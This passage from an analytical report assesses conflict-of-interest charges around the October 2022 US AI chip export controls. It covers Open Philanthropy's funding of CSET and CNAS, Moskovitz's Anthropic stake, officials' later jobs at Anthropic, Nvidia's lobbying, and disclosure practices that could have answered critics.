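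Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) between the two. It objected to proposals for placing outside safety evaluators inside AI companies, and criticised METR, an organisation that tests AI models, for working with RAND. It also presented RAND's dependence on the federal government for more than half its funding as a reason for suspicion, whereas RAND's critics in 2023 had worried about its money from a private foundation.

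The same donors also fund some journalism about AI. The Washington Examiner's earlier article *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* examined the Tarbell Center, which pays the salaries of journalists working in other newsrooms. Its funders include the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Tarbell's director said funders had no control over what the journalists wrote. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

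In October 2026 the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, investigated the groups behind *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which AI company employees asked the government to help slow automated AI development. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) found that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped to organise the letter. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was advising a research institute that got most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Wang inferred from such links that effective altruists had planned the campaign in advance. The links show that the organisers moved in the same circles, but people who share a concern and a funder can support the same letter without a secret plan.

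## Did the funding create a conflict of interest?

A conflict of interest exists when someone with a duty to one party has another interest that could distort their judgement. A judge who owns shares in a company on trial has a conflict even if the verdict is fair, so proving that a conflict existed doesn't prove that anyone acted on it.

Critics of the chip controls use "conflict of interest" for four charges: that donors dictated the think tanks' findings, that donors stood to profit from the policy, that officials served their former employers' interests, and that one foundation's money narrowed the range of views heard in Washington. For the October 2022 rule, the evidence for the first three is weak. The fourth has more support, though it is not strictly a conflict of interest.

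### Did the donor dictate the findings?

Nothing public suggests that Open Philanthropy told CSET what to conclude about chips. Its grants to CSET set broad subjects at most. By contrast, The New York Times reported in 2014 that Norway's foreign ministry had agreed to pay a Washington think tank $5 million, and that the think tank was to press American officials to double spending on a foreign aid programme.

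A donor can also get the findings it wants by funding people who already agree with it. The Washington Examiner, one of Open Philanthropy's most persistent critics, acknowledges that donors often do this. Open Philanthropy said it did so with its grants for Richard Danzig's report and for CSET under Jason Matheny.

However, Matheny was an odd choice for anyone who wanted a ban on AI chips. In the month CSET opened, he told the Commerce Department that such chips were not a desirable target for export controls.

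### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

The financial charge concerns Anthropic, the AI company that Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. That May, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in its first funding round. Jaan Tallinn, who later gave money to RAND, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt were among the other investors, but the announcement does not list how much each invested.

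Moskovitz also served as a board observer, which let him attend meetings but not vote. He is not among the investors named in the announcement of Anthropic's next funding round, which Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX led in 2022.

In early 2025, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit. Forbes estimated that the stake was worth $500 million that November. Tuna said the transfer would let them put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

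A year later, the stake was worth billions, The New York Times reported on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public. Jacobine (2026) quotes the article in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Moskovitz told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. The couple's spokesman would not name the non-profit that holds the stake.

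The transfer means the couple will not profit personally, but it may give others an indirect interest in the share price. If the non-profit sells the shares and gives the money away, the groups it supports will gain from a higher price. As long as the non-profit's name is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether those groups include think tanks that advise on chips.

Greed is also an unlikely motive for the original grants. Open Philanthropy launched CSET two years before Anthropic existed. Forbes put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in 2025, and even all of Anthropic's first funding round equaled about 1 percent of that. The couple say they want to give away the vast majority of their wealth.

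The foundation had a closer personal link to Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped run it when it made its 2021 grants to CSET. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and had joined the company by February 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Federal ethics law treats the financial interests of an official's spouse as the official's own. Karnofsky was not an official, but the reason for the rule, that a spouse's finances can influence a person's decisions, applies to funders too.

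### What Anthropic stood to gain

Anthropic now has a clear commercial interest in the controls. It has no chip sales to lose, and its Chinese competitors would be stronger with more chips. Any chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China is also available to buyers elsewhere.

Anthropic has lobbied for stricter rules several times. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to extend the controls to Nvidia's H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). A month later, it supported keeping and strengthening the controls in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). In its submission to the Commerce Department, Anthropic estimated that powerful AI might emerge by 2027 and said that the first nation to develop it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage".

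In September 2026 Anthropic left ITI, a trade group for technology companies, because the group opposed three bills on chip controls, including one that would require companies to track their AI chips. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that ITI's members include Google and OpenAI. Both compete with the same Chinese laboratories as Anthropic does, so competition from China cannot fully explain Anthropic's position. Dario Amodei's belief in the importance of computing power also predates the company, since he helped write the 2020 paper on scaling laws that convinced Ben Buchanan.

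CSET's researchers cannot have written their main papers on chips to help Anthropic. Most of the papers appeared in 2019 and 2020, before the company existed, and Khan published his long brief in January 2021, four months before Anthropic announced its first investors. The researchers also recommended that American companies keep selling AI chips to Chinese businesses, which would have helped Anthropic's future rivals.

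Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI when CSET's researchers were writing. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from then until 2021. But the money was a donation to OpenAI's non-profit, and Forbes reports that neither the couple nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI.

Moskovitz had a financial interest by the time the government wrote the October 2022 rule, and Open Philanthropy had made large grants to both CSET and CNAS after he invested.

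But the possible gain was remote. Anthropic had around 40 employees when it announced its 2022 funding round, and it did not release its Claude chatbot to the public until March 2023, so it had few customers to lose to a Chinese company. A far-sighted investor might still have expected a chip ban to help American AI laboratories eventually. None of the investigations described in the previous section reports that Moskovitz or anyone at Anthropic asked officials for the rule.

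### Did officials serve their former employers?

Senator Ted Cruz made this charge most formally, in his letters of July 2024. In his letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he asked for a list within two weeks of everyone working there under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act or similar programmes, with each person's office, duties and terms of agreement. He wanted to know who had done the work required within 180 days of President Biden's executive order on AI, because the White House had said that agencies had completed all of it but had hired only 150 people for AI jobs.

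In a footnote, Cruz named two officials who had worked for AI companies. Paul Christiano had led a research team at OpenAI before joining the government's AI Safety Institute, and Tantum Collins had spent five years at Google DeepMind before joining the National Security Council. Their past jobs were a reason to ask about conflicts, but Cruz gave no evidence that either man still served his old employer. Later that year, he asked the Justice Department about foreign influence on AI policy, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024).

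Open Philanthropy and Horizon had already answered similar charges in 2023. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy said it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. He added that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, before they had their own legal entity. Open Philanthropy was therefore closer to the programme at first than an ordinary donor, even if it left the choice of fellows to others. Horizon later repeated to the Washington Examiner that it does not screen fellows for ideology.

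These replies concern fellows, most of whom arrived after Biden had approved the chip controls. Buchanan's statement is more relevant, although he made it in 2026 and to the Examiner, not Cruz. He told the Examiner that he followed the ethics rules and answered only to the White House.

The known facts support Buchanan's account, though he is not a neutral witness to his own conduct. The government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary, and the university had no obvious financial stake in Nvidia's sales to China. The officials from CSET also helped impose a chip ban that CSET had advised against, which is hard to explain if they were acting on its behalf.

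Critics have also asked about the jobs officials later took. Tarun Chhabra "led the development of US policy on export controls", according to his Aspen Security Forum biography, *Tarun Chhabra*, and now heads national security policy at Anthropic. In March 2026, Trump adviser David Sacks wrote on X that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). Anthropic's hiring had already annoyed Trump officials, according to Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*, from a Daily Beast gossip newsletter, lists Buchanan as an adviser to the company.

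Chhabra could have favoured Anthropic because he hoped to work there, but this is more plausible for the rules he worked on near the end of the Biden administration than for those of 2022. In 2022 Anthropic was a small research company, and he would have had to foresee that it would want him three years later. By the end of the administration it was much larger, although there is no public evidence that he was then discussing a job there. Anthropic may simply have hired people who already agreed with it.

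The clearest overlap of duties involves Matheny and dates from 2023. That September, Anthropic described a new trust with the power to choose some of the company's directors and eventually a majority. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists Matheny, by then the head of RAND, among the first five trustees. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but they must ensure that it balances its investors' interests against the public's.

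In October 2023, while Matheny was a trustee, Biden signed the executive order that RAND had helped with. The same month, Matheny told his staff that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls. He was therefore helping to oversee an AI company while leading a think tank that advised the government on AI companies.

Matheny left the trust that December to "preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. All of this happened after the original chip controls. Anthropic later announced that Richard Fontaine, chief executive of CNAS, had joined the trust.

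### Did the money narrow the debate?

Research suggests that donors can influence think tanks without giving orders. In *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas used interviews with analysts and grant managers to study think tanks that work on nuclear weapons policy. They found that money from funders with a stake in nuclear weapons encouraged self-censorship and filtered out some perspectives. This resembles the "chilling effect" that Brendan Bordelon described, although Egeland and Pelopidas studied a different field.

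Self-censorship about the chip controls was not complete. CNAS circulated an attack on them within months, and two CSET researchers later criticised them in Foreign Affairs. Opponents of the controls also had the support of some of the richest companies in the world.

The foundation's money probably had more effect on which policies analysts studied in detail. By January 2021 an official who wanted to restrict lithography machines could turn to Khan's plan, but one who wanted to negotiate with China on AI accidents would have struggled to find anything as thorough. Open Philanthropy had funded some work of that kind, but its grant for the CNAS working group with Chinese and Russian experts was about a thousandth of what it gave CSET. That comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because CSET studied many subjects besides chips and other donors also funded talks with China.

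The money also broadened the debate. Officials at the Commerce Department had little technical expertise, and many of the people who understood chipmaking machines worked for the companies that sold them. Without CSET, officials would have depended more on those companies for advice.

The charge of a financial conflict of interest may become stronger. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls the foundation, now named Coefficient Giving, "a favorite of Anthropic executives". Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public.

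*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. If Anthropic's staff become major donors to think tanks, the analysts they fund will advise on policies that affect their donors' wealth. When CSET wrote its main papers on chips, its donors' wealth did not depend on Anthropic.

### Industry money and other interests

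Other people and companies with money at stake were also trying to influence chip policy. The table compares their interests with those of Moskovitz and Tuna.

| Interest | Stake in the October 2022 controls | Part in the debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Up to $400 million in sales at immediate risk | Lobbied against the limits |
| American toolmakers | Sales to advanced Chinese factories | Hired a lobbying firm and wrote to Congress and agencies |
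| Defence contractors | No direct stake, but they benefit from military rivalry with China | Gave CNAS $6.7 million |
| Eric Schmidt | Had invested in Anthropic | Chaired the AI Commission and funded think tank projects and government posts |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Had invested in Anthropic | Funded CSET and CNAS through their foundation |

Nvidia had more to lose from the rule than Anthropic had to gain. The rule put at risk Nvidia sales worth more than three times Anthropic's first funding round. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2024, according to The Wire China, but Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled because the company as a whole was growing so fast.

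A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn". Five people said that in private meetings its representatives often dismissed supporters of the controls as stupid or uninformed. In March 2025 Samuel Hammond, an economist at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation think tank, published a report on chip smuggling that criticised Nvidia. The company asked to meet him within an hour and told him there was no evidence that its chips were reaching China illegally.

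Nvidia also publicly accused Anthropic that spring of telling tall tales about smuggling. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company". Nvidia told The Wire China that commercial chip sales were no more dangerous than sales of airliners and pickup trucks.

The toolmakers were less confrontational and seem to have done better. A person familiar with their talks with the government said they cooperated enough to convince many officials that narrow, targeted rules would work. The rules then let them keep doing "a ton of business in China", which this person thought may have been a mistake.

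Schmidt fits the critics' description better than Moskovitz does, because he held a public role. He chaired the AI Commission when it recommended controls on chipmaking machines in March 2021, and Anthropic announced his investment less than three months later. His philanthropic venture also funded think tank work on chip controls, and he reportedly paid for associates' posts in the White House science office while Matheny worked there.

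Even so, the AI Commission's advice on AI chips would have done little for Anthropic, because it would have let Chinese companies keep buying the chips.

The companies' lobbying does not excuse undisclosed conflicts at think tanks. Anyone who meets with Nvidia knows it sells chips and can discount its advice accordingly. Officials listen to a think tank partly because they believe it has no commercial interest, so they need to know who funds its work.

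### Which disclosures would have answered the critics

Much of the information was already public: Open Philanthropy published its grants, CSET listed its donors, and Anthropic named its investors. The largest gap was in the government's records. Agencies do not have to report staff borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to the central personnel office. The terms of Buchanan's move became widely known only when the Washington Examiner obtained them five years later. The White House could have answered most questions about whom he served by publishing the agreement in 2021, with a list of any matters he had to avoid.

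Moskovitz and Tuna could still name the non-profit that holds their Anthropic shares and say whether it will fund work on AI policy. Their foundation could use the page for each AI grant to disclose its leaders' financial and family ties to AI companies. When it cites research it had a part in, it could also describe that part more fully than it did with Danzig's report.

Think tanks could name the funder in every paper, along with any role their leaders hold at companies the paper might affect. For CNAS's work on chips, that would include Fontaine's seat on Anthropic's trust. Some publications and public bodies already make similar disclosures. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient Giving funds the publication. When Chhabra was due to testify to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in February 2026,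 the commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026) listed both his job at Anthropic and his time at CSET.
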